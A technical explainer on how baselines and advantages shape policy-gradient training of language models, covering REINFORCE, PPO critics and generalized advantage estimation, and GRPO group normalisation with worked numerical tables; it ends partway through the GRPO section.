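# Baselines and relative advantage in policy-gradient training of language models

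## How does a score change a language model, and what is a baseline?

Policy-gradient training uses scores to improve a language model. The model answers a prompt, a program or a second network gives the answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Developers use this method after a model's first training on text, to fit the model to human preferences and improve its reasoning. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the standard algorithm for this training. They present Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used, as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources. Both build on REINFORCE, an older and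 simpler algorithm.

These algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the score before using it to update the model. The baseline is typically an estimate of the model's average score on the same prompt. If the difference is positive, training makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Training can therefore make a good answer less likely if the model usually writes a better one, and a poor answer more likely if it usually writes a worse one. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the baseline comes from, and we can answer much of that question with the algebra of REINFORCE.

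For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write in response, then samples one at random according to those probabilities. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called a *policy*, and one complete response is an *output*. Each output receives a number called its *reward*. The reward may come from a checker, such as a program that compares the last line of a solution with the known result, or from a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs, usually after being trained on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better.

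### From a reward to an update

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability of output y, r(y) for its reward, and J for the *expected reward*, which is the average reward of the policy's outputs weighted by their probabilities:

J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible outputs y.

Training is meant to raise J, averaged over many prompts. Changing the model does not change the reward of any given output, so J can rise only if probability moves from some outputs to others.

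The direction in which to move the parameters is the gradient ∇J, the list of derivatives of J with respect to each parameter. Since the rewards are constants, ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible outputs is astronomical. The way round it is a rule from calculus that OpenAI's *Part 3*, the introduction to policy optimization in its Spinning Up teaching material, calls the log-derivative trick: ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting it gives

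∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r ∇log π],

where E stands for the average over outputs drawn from the policy. This is the policy gradient. The sum has become an average, and a sample is enough to estimate an average.

The algorithm draws an output y from the model, obtains its reward r(y), and computes ∇log π(y), the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. It then takes a step of size η r(y) along that direction, where η is a small number called the learning rate. A large positive reward produces a long step towards y, and a negative reward produces a step away from it. The algorithm uses the reward only as a multiplier and never differentiates it, so the checker can be any program that returns a number.

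A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Mishra and colleagues point out that if the only reward arrives at the end, the same number multiplies the term for every token, including the filler. For many purposes, one can then treat an entire output as a single choice from a very large set of possible outputs.

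The *sampled update* is the change to the model computed from the outputs that the policy produced. The *expected update* is the average of the sampled update over all the outputs that the policy could have produced, weighted by their probability. For REINFORCE, the expected update equals η∇J, but a sampled update can point in almost any direction.

### Subtracting a baseline

The baseline was part of REINFORCE from the start. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined the update as

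η (r − b) ∇log π(y),

and the middle term of the acronym refers to it: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline b, and the current name for that difference is the *advantage*.

Subtracting b looks as though it should change what the model learns. On average it does not, provided that b does not depend on the output drawn. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero:

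Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The left-hand side also equals E[∇log π], by the log-derivative trick. A constant b can move outside the average, so E[b ∇log π] = b E[∇log π] = 0. The term the baseline adds to the update therefore has mean zero, and E[(r − b) ∇log π] = E[r ∇log π]. Williams proved this for networks of random units, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) gives the argument in a few lines.

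The condition on b allows many kinds of baseline. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier in training, on the current parameters, or on the rewards of other outputs drawn independently for the same prompt. It may also come from a critic, a separate network that predicts the reward still to come, as in PPO. It must not depend on the output being scored, because then b could not be moved outside the average. If b equaled that output's own reward, for example, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. GRPO, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, departs slightly from the condition because its baseline is the average reward of a whole group of outputs, including the one being scored. For a group of n independent draws, this multiplies the expected update by (n − 1)/n, which makes the update slightly shorter but doesn't change its direction. The proof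 also assumes that the outputs come from the current policy, not an older version of it.

A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, but it can reduce the noise in the sampled updates. Suppose that all the rewards for a prompt fall between 100 and 101. Without a baseline, each sampled update pushes up the probability of its own output with a weight of about 100. The useful information is a difference in reward of at most 1, and it takes many samples for the large pushes to nearly cancel and reveal it. Subtracting 100 from each reward first removes most of this noise. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter treat this as an example of a control variate, a general statistical technique for estimating the average of one quantity by subtracting a second quantity that has a known average and rises and falls with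 the first. Here the second quantity is b ∇log π, whose average is zero.

Williams said that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline b to another. The common choice is the expected reward, or an estimate of it. OpenAI's intuition for this choice is that an agent that gets what it expected should "feel" neutral about the result. The expected reward only roughly minimises the noise (variance) in general, although Mishra and colleagues call it the variance-minimising choice.

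The simplest counterexample is a 1990 result by Peter Dayan, which Weaver and Tao restate. If only two outputs are possible, the best baseline weights each output's reward by the probability of the *other* output. Suppose the policy produces a correct output with probability 0.9 and reward 1, and a wrong one with probability 0.1 and reward 0. Dayan's baseline is then 0.1, which gives the correct output an advantage of 0.9 and the wrong one an advantage of −0.1. Both draws produce the same update, so there is no noise. If the baseline is instead the expected reward of 0.9, drawing the wrong output produces an update 81 times as large as drawing the correct one, although the average update is the same as with Dayan's baseline.

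Greensmith and colleagues showed that the best constant baseline is a weighted average of the rewards, where each output's weight is proportional to its probability times the squared length of its ∇log π. Any other constant baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the best one. The plain expected reward is a good choice if the reward and that squared length are nearly independent. Weaver and Tao had earlier shown that the average reward is exactly the best baseline for tasks that run indefinitely, but only in the limit as the discount factor (a number below one that shrinks the weight of later rewards) approaches one. In their test on a three-state decision problem, the best constant baseline was about 0.6 of the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very near the average at 0.99. The expected reward is thus a convenient and usually decent baseline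 for reducing noise.

### Where the comparison comes from

The expected reward turns up in the gradient even if nobody subtracts anything. To see it, suppose that the policy has one adjustable number z(a) for each whole output a. These numbers are *logits*, and the policy turns them into probabilities with the softmax function: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total,

π(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(y).

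Raising one logit raises the probability of that output and, through the division, lowers all the others. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to z(a) is 1 − π(a) if y is the output a, and −π(a) if y is anything else. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) takes this derivative as its starting point. Putting it into E[r ∇log π] gives two terms. The first collects the cases in which the policy draws a and contributes π(a) r(a). The second, −π(a) r(y), applies to every draw and averages to −π(a) J. Together,

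∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

This is the logit identity. Adding a baseline b changes the first term to π(a)(r(a) − b) and the second to −π(a)(J − b), so b cancels. The expected push on an output's logit therefore depends on how its reward compares with the expected reward, with any admissible baseline or none.

This is because the probabilities must sum to one. Raising the logit of a gives a extra probability, which comes from the other outputs in proportion to their own probabilities. The average reward increases if r(a) is higher than the average reward of the outputs that lose probability, and working out the change gives the factor r(a) − J. Maximising the average reward therefore already involves comparing each output with the rest. If each output instead had an independent weight, with no constraint on their sum, raising the weight of any output with a positive reward would increase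 the total. An output with a reward of 8 would then go up regardless of the rewards of the other outputs.

For example, suppose the policy produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward model scores them 9, 8 and 6 out of ten. The expected reward is then J = 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 8.1.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward − J | Logit gradient | Reward after subtracting 10 | New reward − new J |
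|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | +0.9 | +0.45 | −1 | +0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | −2.1 | −0.42 | −4 | −2.1 |

Output B scores 8 out of 10, but the expected update lowers its logit. A direct calculation confirms this without the identity. Raising B's logit by 0.01 increases its probability by 0.0021, of which 0.0015 comes from A and 0.0006 from C. The expected score gains 0.0021 × 8 = 0.0168 from B and loses 0.0015 × 9 + 0.0006 × 6 = 0.0171 from A and C. It therefore falls by 0.0003, which is the step of 0.01 times the gradient of −0.03.

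Subtracting 10 from every reward makes all three rewards negative (−1, −2 and −4) and lowers J to −1.9. The difference between each reward and J stays the same, so the logit gradients don't change. The expected update strengthens A even when its reward is −1, because A has the highest reward of the three, and weakens B even when its reward is 8, because B's reward is slightly below the average, J.

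The three gradients sum to zero, as they would for any rewards and probabilities. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* notes that these updates leave the sum of the logits unchanged and only redistribute probability. One full step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. J rises to about 8.43, so B's reward of 8 is now further below J than before.

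The sign of an output's logit gradient usually matches the direction in which its probability moves, but not always. If B's reward is raised from 8 to 8.2, J becomes 8.16, so B is now above average and its logit gradient is positive, at +0.012. But A's logit rises by far more, so B's probability falls after the softmax divides by the new total. Similarly, an output just below the average can become more probable even though its logit falls. These cases arise close to the average, where the output's own logit changes little. In the original example, all three probabilities move in the same direction as their logits.

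### One draw against the average of many

In practice, an algorithm works from a few sampled outputs rather than the expected update, and the baseline strongly affects the update from each sample. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) states that, for a softmax policy, the logit of the sampled output a changes by η(1 − π(a))(r − b), and the logit of every other output y changes by −ηπ(y)(r − b). Since 1 − π(a) is positive, the sampled output's logit rises if its reward r is above the baseline b and falls if it is below.

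Applied to the three outputs, with a learning rate of 1, the rule gives these changes:

| Output drawn | Chance | Changes to the logits of A, B, C with no baseline | Changes to the logits of A, B, C with b = 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +4.5, −2.7, −1.8 | +0.45, −0.27, −0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | −4.0, +5.6, −1.6 | +0.05, −0.07, +0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | −3.0, −1.8, +4.8 | +1.05, +0.63, −1.68 |
| Weighted average | | +0.45, −0.03, −0.42 | +0.45, −0.03, −0.42 |

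Without a baseline, the algorithm compares B with A and C only across draws. A single draw of B raises its logit by 5.6, an amount that depends on B's 8 points but not on the scores of A or C. B's logit falls by 2.7 when the policy draws A and by 1.8 when it draws C. It rises on 30 per cent of draws and falls on 70 per cent, and the weighted average of the three changes is −0.03, as the identity requires.

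With the baseline at 8.1, drawing B directly lowers B by 0.07, so the relative judgement is now visible in a single step. The expected update, in the bottom row of the table, is the same in both columns, so that judgement was already present on average without the baseline. Some sampled updates still disagree with the expected one. Drawing C raises B by 0.63, because the probability C loses is redistributed to the other options.

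The baseline reduces noise. The variances of the three logit changes sum to about 37 without a baseline and about 0.64 with b = 8.1, so an average over draws would need about 58 times as many draws without the baseline to be equally precise. The formula of Greensmith and colleagues gives a best constant baseline of about 7.67 for this example, which lowers the total variance to about 0.53. That baseline is below J because the rarer outputs have longer gradients and, in this example, lower rewards.

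At that baseline, which gives the least noise, the advantage of B is positive, about +0.33, so the update raises B's logit whenever the policy draws B. With the expected reward J as the baseline, the update lowers B's logit whenever the policy draws B. On average over all draws, both baselines lower B's logit by the same 0.03. The sign of an output's advantage depends on both the reward and the baseline, and it is guaranteed to match the direction of the expected change in that output's logit only if the baseline equals J.

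With no baseline, subtracting 10 from every reward also changes the individual steps but not the expected change. Drawing A, whose reward is now −1, lowers A's logit by 0.5 instead of raising it by 4.5, while the expected change stays at +0.45. If the baseline is the expected reward and shifts with the rewards, the individual steps don't change either. Lecture slides from McGill University (2023) say that raising all the rewards has no effect on the gradient bandit, the textbook version of this set-up with a handful of actions and no prompt, because the baseline adapts to the new level. An actual training run takes a limited number of noisy steps, and we can't tell from the averages how a baseline affects where the run ends up.

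### Outputs that share parameters

A language model computes logits for the next token, using the same parameters for every position, output and prompt. It doesn't have a separate logit for each complete output that can be adjusted independently, so only part of the argument applies to it.

The proof that the baseline has no effect on the expected update still holds, because it uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt still does not change the expected update either. The logit identity also has a counterpart for tokens. If the logits at each point in a text could be adjusted independently, the expected push on a candidate token would be the probability of reaching that point, times the probability of the token there, times the change in expected reward from choosing the token.

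The guarantee about any particular output no longer holds when parameters are shared, because a step meant for one output also moves others. Suppose that A and B are nearly the same text, so that a step that raises either one's logit by 1 also raises the other's by 0.8, while C has nothing in common with either. B's own contribution is still −0.03, but it also receives 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 from A, for a total of +0.33. The exact gradient of the expected reward therefore raises B's probability even though B is below average.

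Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied a harmful case of this spillover in game-playing agents. In one of their examples, an agent walks down a corridor towards a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so its advantage is negative and training lowers its logit at the rate given by the logit identity, the product of probability and advantage. The same parameters produce the logit for "descend" at the staircase, so the probability of descending there also falls before the agent has ever reached it, even though descending there is correct. For policies whose logits are linear in shared features, they proved that this decline is at least exponential in the accumulated updates, as long as the features of the visited and unvisited situations stay aligned. In the deep networks they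 trained, the correlation between these features ranged from 0.4 to 0.8.

Those agents played the games Craftax and MiniHack, and the figures do not carry over to language models. The mechanism can also occur in language models, however, because it requires only shared parameters. In a real model, π(a)(r(a) − J) is therefore the direct push on an output. The change in the output's probability also depends on which other outputs the model treats as similar.

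## How does PPO compare an output with what was expected of it?

PPO's baseline comes from a critic, which predicts the reward of the finished output from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The baseline therefore changes as the policy generates more tokens. It should rise after a good opening and fall after a mistake, so PPO can give different advantages to different tokens in the same output.

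Let s be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and V(s) the critic's prediction at that point. The correct value of V(s) is the mean final reward the policy would get if it wrote the rest of the output from s many times. If a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, this mean is the probability that the policy will get the answer right from s. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the training program fits the critic to estimate it while training the policy. According to OpenAI, the simplest way to fit the critic is to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

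### From predictions to advantages

Each new token takes the text from s to a slightly longer s′. The one-step error compares the critic's predictions before and after:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

r is any reward that arrives with this token, and γ is the discount factor, which developers usually set to 1 for language models. Some developers also include a KL penalty in r at each token for moving away from a reference model. Without this penalty, r is zero until the last token, so δ for every earlier token is the change in the critic's prediction. At the last token, δ is the final reward minus the last prediction, because nothing remains to predict.

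A single δ judges a token entirely by the critic's next prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, added the later errors as well, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the later errors count. At λ = 0 only the token's own δ remains. At λ = 1, with γ = 1 and a single final reward R, every prediction except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

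A_t = [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s_t),

where T is the last token. The advantage of a token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

Suppose a checker that gives partial credit scores an output 0.4, and the critic predicted 0.2 from the prompt alone. The first token gets an advantage of +0.2, so PPO raises its probability. An output to an easier prompt scores 0.8, but the critic predicted 0.9, so its first token gets an advantage of −0.1 and PPO lowers its probability. If the critic's predictions stay at those levels throughout each output, every token gets the same advantage as the first, and PPO reinforces the output that scored 0.4 but not the one that scored 0.8.

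The critic's predictions can also change from one token to the next. For example, it might predict 0.3 before the first token of a three-token output, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third, and the final reward might be 0.5.

| Token | Prediction before it | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.325 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.1 |
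| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

All three tokens share the reward of 0.5, yet PPO raises the probability of the first and lowers the probability of the other two. The first token raised the predicted reward from 0.3 to 0.7, and the rest of the output lost part of that gain. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that at λ = 1 the gap between the advantages of two neighbouring tokens equals the change in prediction between them. Here the first token's advantage is 0.4 higher than the second's because the prediction rose by 0.4.

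This split can't happen at λ = 1 if the reward is always 0 or 1 and the predictions stay between those numbers, because R − V is then never negative in a correct output and never positive in a wrong one. It can happen with a smaller λ. Suppose a wrong step in a solution drops the prediction from 0.9 to 0.2, and the policy corrects the mistake 100 tokens later and reaches a correct answer. At λ = 1, the wrong step gets 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. At λ = 0.95, the later rise in the prediction is multiplied by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the wrong step gets about −0.7. PPO then makes the wrong step less likely even though the final answer was correct, which is desirable if the critic's lower prediction was accurate.

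### The sign and the clipping limit

Generating outputs is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the outputs no longer come from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the same data often change a policy destructively. Their remedy uses the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. The ratio starts at 1, and for each token PPO maximises

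min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A common value of ε is 0.2.

If A is positive, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2, then stays flat. For a token sampled with probability 0.50, this means the objective gives no further increase once the probability passes 0.60. If A is negative, the objective rises as ρ falls to 0.8, which for the same token is a probability of 0.40, then stays flat. Each limit applies in only one direction. If a token has a positive advantage but updates meant for other tokens have lowered its ratio to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped term, so PPO still works to raise the token's probability.

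The sign of the advantage therefore determines which limit applies. Either limit can apply to an output with a reward of 0.8, depending on the baseline the critic supplies. The size of the advantage doesn't change the limits. Tokens with advantages of +0.01 and +5 both stop being pushed up when their ratios reach 1.2, although the second will normally get there sooner. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when every ratio is 1. On later steps it removes the incentive to move a ratio past its limit, but a large step can still overshoot. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

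A limit on the ratio gives rare tokens little room to grow. With an upper limit of 1.2, a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding further increases. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Without this change, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, fell from 60 to 46 per cent.

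### What happens if the critic is wrong

Suppose the policy would average a reward of 0.2 from some point in an output, but the critic predicts 0.5. If the sampled output scores 0.4, the advantage is −0.1 when it should be +0.2, so the update lowers the probability of tokens it should have made more likely.

When λ = 1, errors in V(s) add noise to the gradient estimate but do not bias it, because V(s) depends only on the text before the token and is therefore an admissible baseline.

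At λ below 1 the later predictions no longer cancel, and they depend on the token that PPO is judging. Write e(s) for the critic's error at s. With γ = 1, the error in the advantage is

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) [ e(s_{t+1}) + λ e(s_{t+2}) + … ].

The term −e(s_t) averages out, as any baseline does, but the bracket generally does not, because a different token would have led to different text and different errors. The bracket disappears if λ = 1 or if the critic is accurate. This is consistent with what Schulman, Moritz and colleagues found, that λ < 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

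Suppose the policy chooses between tokens X and Y with equal probability. The average final reward is 0.6 after X and 0.4 after Y, but the critic wrongly predicts a lower reward after X (0.3) than after Y (0.5). At λ = 1, the expected update makes X more likely because it uses the actual rewards. At λ = 0, it makes Y more likely because it uses the critic's predictions, and collecting more outputs won't correct this error.

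Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, claim that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. But their derivation removes only the prediction at the current point. The later predictions remain, so the claim holds in general only at λ = 1. Their own experiments show why people accept some bias anyway. With a critic they had trained in advance, the AIME score was 29.4 per cent at λ = 1, 41.9 at 0.99, 41.3 at 0.95 and 34.3 at 0.9. The benefit of less noise seems to have outweighed the harm from a little bias, at least with that critic.

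*LightningRL* (2026) describes training for language models that write text in blocks instead of token by token, and reports that adding a critic clearly reduced accuracy. It conjectures that the critic's errors outweighed a weak signal and frequently flipped the sign of the advantage, but nobody on the project measured these flips.

### How good critics are in practice

Yuan and colleagues studied a failure caused by how the critic is set up before training. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks turn text into a number. But a reward model learns to score finished outputs and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it predicts a low reward early on and a higher one as the text fills up, so δ is positive for many tokens in a row, whatever the tokens are. They found that this inflation was largest in the earliest tokens. Their model's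 outputs became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Since their checker looked only at the final answer, not length, they attributed this to the skewed advantages.

The repaired version of PPO differs from plain PPO in two ways. The critic is first trained on outputs from a fixed policy, before policy training begins. Its training targets also use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages keep a lower λ. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, because the final reward has almost no weight that far back. With outputs of up to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6 per cent on AIME, GRPO 35.8 and the repaired PPO 41.9.

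*VAPO*, from an overlapping team, extended these repairs and also increased the policy's λ with the length of the output, from 0.98 for 1,000 tokens to 0.998 for 10,000. Yue and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 5 per cent on AIME 2024 with plain PPO and 60 per cent with the full method. DAPO, a strong method without a critic, scored 50 per cent. The VAPO score fell to 11 per cent without the critic's advance training, and to 33 per cent when the critic and policy used the same λ.

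Wang and colleagues did not see that lead over critic-free methods when they ran the VAPO recipe on smaller models. VAPO averaged 32.0 per cent across seven mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 35.4 for GRPO, and 37.6 against 38.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The recipe may need a larger model or more careful tuning, but these results make it hard to say that a repaired critic generally outperforms critic-free methods.

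Repairs to the starting point also leave another problem untouched. Researchers can check a critic by stopping an output partway, letting the policy finish it many times and averaging the rewards. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, did this and found that the averages often jumped sharply within an output while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of the cause is the squared-error loss. Every token in an output has the same target, the final reward R, and for predictions v_t with mean v̄ the average loss splits into two parts:

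mean of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + mean of (v_t − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the output, so the loss on an output is lowest if all its predictions are equal. With unlimited data this would not matter, because the best prediction at each point would still be the true average, but in practice the policy seldom generates the same partial text twice. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share almost all their text, produce nearly the same update to the critic. Training the critic at only three well-separated points per output reduced its error by 36 per cent at 30 per cent of the way through the output, by 11 per cent at 60 per cent, and by 21 per cent at 90 per cent.

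PPO loses much of what distinguishes it from simpler methods when the critic's prediction hardly changes from token to token. Every token of an output then gets nearly the same advantage, as it would with one baseline for the whole output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a standard critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the estimated chance of success. Between points a tenth of an output apart, the critic got the direction right 50.34 per cent of the time early in training and 45.91 per cent at the end, no better than chance. In one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 after a false claim, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. These figures concern changes in the prediction, which at λ = 1 determine how neighbouring tokens' advantages rank but not whether those advantages are positive or negative.

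Their own critic builds its prediction by adding a contribution from each token. With it, average mathematics scores were 7.0 points higher than with PPO for the smaller model and 8.4 points higher for the larger. Better tracking probably doesn't explain all of that gain, because in a controlled comparison the new critic got the direction right only 52.7 per cent of the time, against 50.7 per cent for a standard critic with the same loss. They also report that the advantages had the correct sign 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often than in PPO. But their rewards are 0 or 1 and λ is 1, so an unnormalised advantage can have the wrong sign only if a prediction falls outside the range 0 to 1. Only the standard critic can make such predictions, so some of the improvement may come simply from keeping predictions within that range.

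Critics do better on other measurements. The usual measure is explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a critic with explained variance below zero adds more noise to the advantages than it removes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the critic was poor for roughly the first 150 training steps, and replacing its predictions with the average reward for the first 50 steps made training faster and steadier. Even so, PPO had a higher success rate than GRPO on Sokoban (0.314 to 0.156), another grid game (0.611 to 0.234) and a shopping task (0.252 to 0.143). On mathematics the two were almost level, at 0.373 for PPO and 0.379 for GRPO. The critic seems to have helped more on tasks where the model acts over several turns.

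*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), on models that learn when to use tools, reports explained variances of 0.79 and 0.76 for critics with 7 and 3 billion parameters. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the flat predictions, because a critic can explain much of the variance by predicting lower scores for harder prompts and still miss where a solution goes wrong. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that as PPO training went on, the critic got better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones while its predictions varied less within each output.

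### Why many developers dropped the critic

A critic is another large network to store and train, and its usefulness depends on its accuracy. In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that training on human preferences doesn't need most of PPO's machinery, and that variants of REINFORCE without a critic did better. Long reasoning strengthened the case for dropping the critic, since it has to predict a single reward at the end from thousands of intermediate points. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) says practitioners moved to simpler methods because an accurate critic is difficult and costly to train, and proposes a critic that reasons in text before predicting.

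*VinePPO* (2024) describes a method that keeps the comparison at each point but replaces the value network. It estimates V(s) by having the policy finish a partial output several times and averaging the rewards. The method consistently beat PPO on mathematics, but it needs extra generation at every point it evaluates. GRPO also removes the value network, but it uses its group average as a single baseline for the whole output.

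### Comparing outputs across a batch

Many PPO programs also compare each output with the rest of its batch, which usually mixes outputs to many prompts. They normalise the critic-based advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. The division only rescales the advantages, but the subtraction can change their signs. If three advantages are +0.03, +0.20 and +0.40, their average is +0.21, and subtracting it turns the first into −0.18. PPO then makes that output less likely, even though it did slightly better than the critic predicted, because the others exceeded their predictions by more. The same can happen to a correct answer to an easy prompt. Subtracting the average helps when a policy improves quickly and the critic lags behind, because all the predictions are then too low and the subtraction removes the error they share.

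REINFORCE++, which Jian Hu published in 2025, has no critic, and its basic form compares each output's reward with the batch average. If a batch consists of the output that scored 0.4 when 0.2 was expected and the one that scored 0.8 when 0.9 was expected, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the normalised advantages are −1 and +1. With an accurate critic, the advantages were +0.2 and −0.1. The signs are reversed because comparing rewards with the batch average mostly shows which prompt was easier.

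Subtracting the average of a large batch barely changes the direction of the expected update, because one output has almost no influence on that average. But the update gets noisier the further the batch average is from a prompt's own best baseline, so the noise is greatest when a batch mixes very easy prompts with very hard ones.

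## How does GRPO compare an output with others to the same prompt?

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of several outputs to the same prompt, so it doesn't mix easy prompts with hard ones as a batch average does. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, and other developers have since published many variants. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. All ten subtract the group average from each output's reward, but they scale the result differently, which affects what the model learns.

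### From a group of outputs to an update

The training program takes a prompt and samples G outputs from the current policy. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, give eight as a typical number, since generating outputs is expensive. A checker or reward model then scores the outputs, and the program computes the mean r̄ of the G rewards and their standard deviation σ (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). The advantage of output i is

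A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ.

Every token of the output gets this advantage. The program then takes one or more gradient steps on the group, using PPO's clipping limits and often a KL penalty. The original version of GRPO divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite r_i − r̄ as the average of the differences r_i − r_j over all outputs j in the group. The advantages in a group therefore sum to zero and depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change them either, because GRPO divides by σ.

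A *leave-one-out baseline* is the mean m_i of the other G − 1 rewards, without the reward of the output being judged. Since r̄ = (r_i + (G − 1) m_i) / G, the two baselines are related by

r_i − m_i = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − r̄).

If four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the group mean gives the success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Subtracting the leave-one-out baseline gives +1 and −0.33, which are 4/3 times as large. The signs always agree. The leave-one-out baseline therefore removes the factor (G − 1)/G by which the group mean shrinks the expected update, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

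The factor has little practical effect. Most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues showed that, without a KL penalty, AdamW almost exactly cancels any constant that multiplies all the rewards. With a penalty, the constant matters because it changes the strength of the rewards relative to the penalty.

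A single baseline per prompt is cruder than a critic in tasks that take several turns. Mishra and colleagues object that when rewards arrive during the task, the advantage GRPO gives to a late turn also includes rewards from earlier turns, and they call this a bias that grows with each turn. This error in the advantage only adds noise to the update, because the earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy writes a late token and so act like a baseline.

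### Groups of passes and failures

Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct output and 0 to a wrong one, and k of the G outputs are correct. Then the mean is k/G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, and the advantages are

correct: +√((G − k)/k), wrong: −√(k/(G − k)).

For a group of eight:

| Correct outputs | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | σ | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
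| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The rarer result gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. A lone success gets √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of 8, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. No output can get an advantage above √(G − 1), whatever the rewards are.

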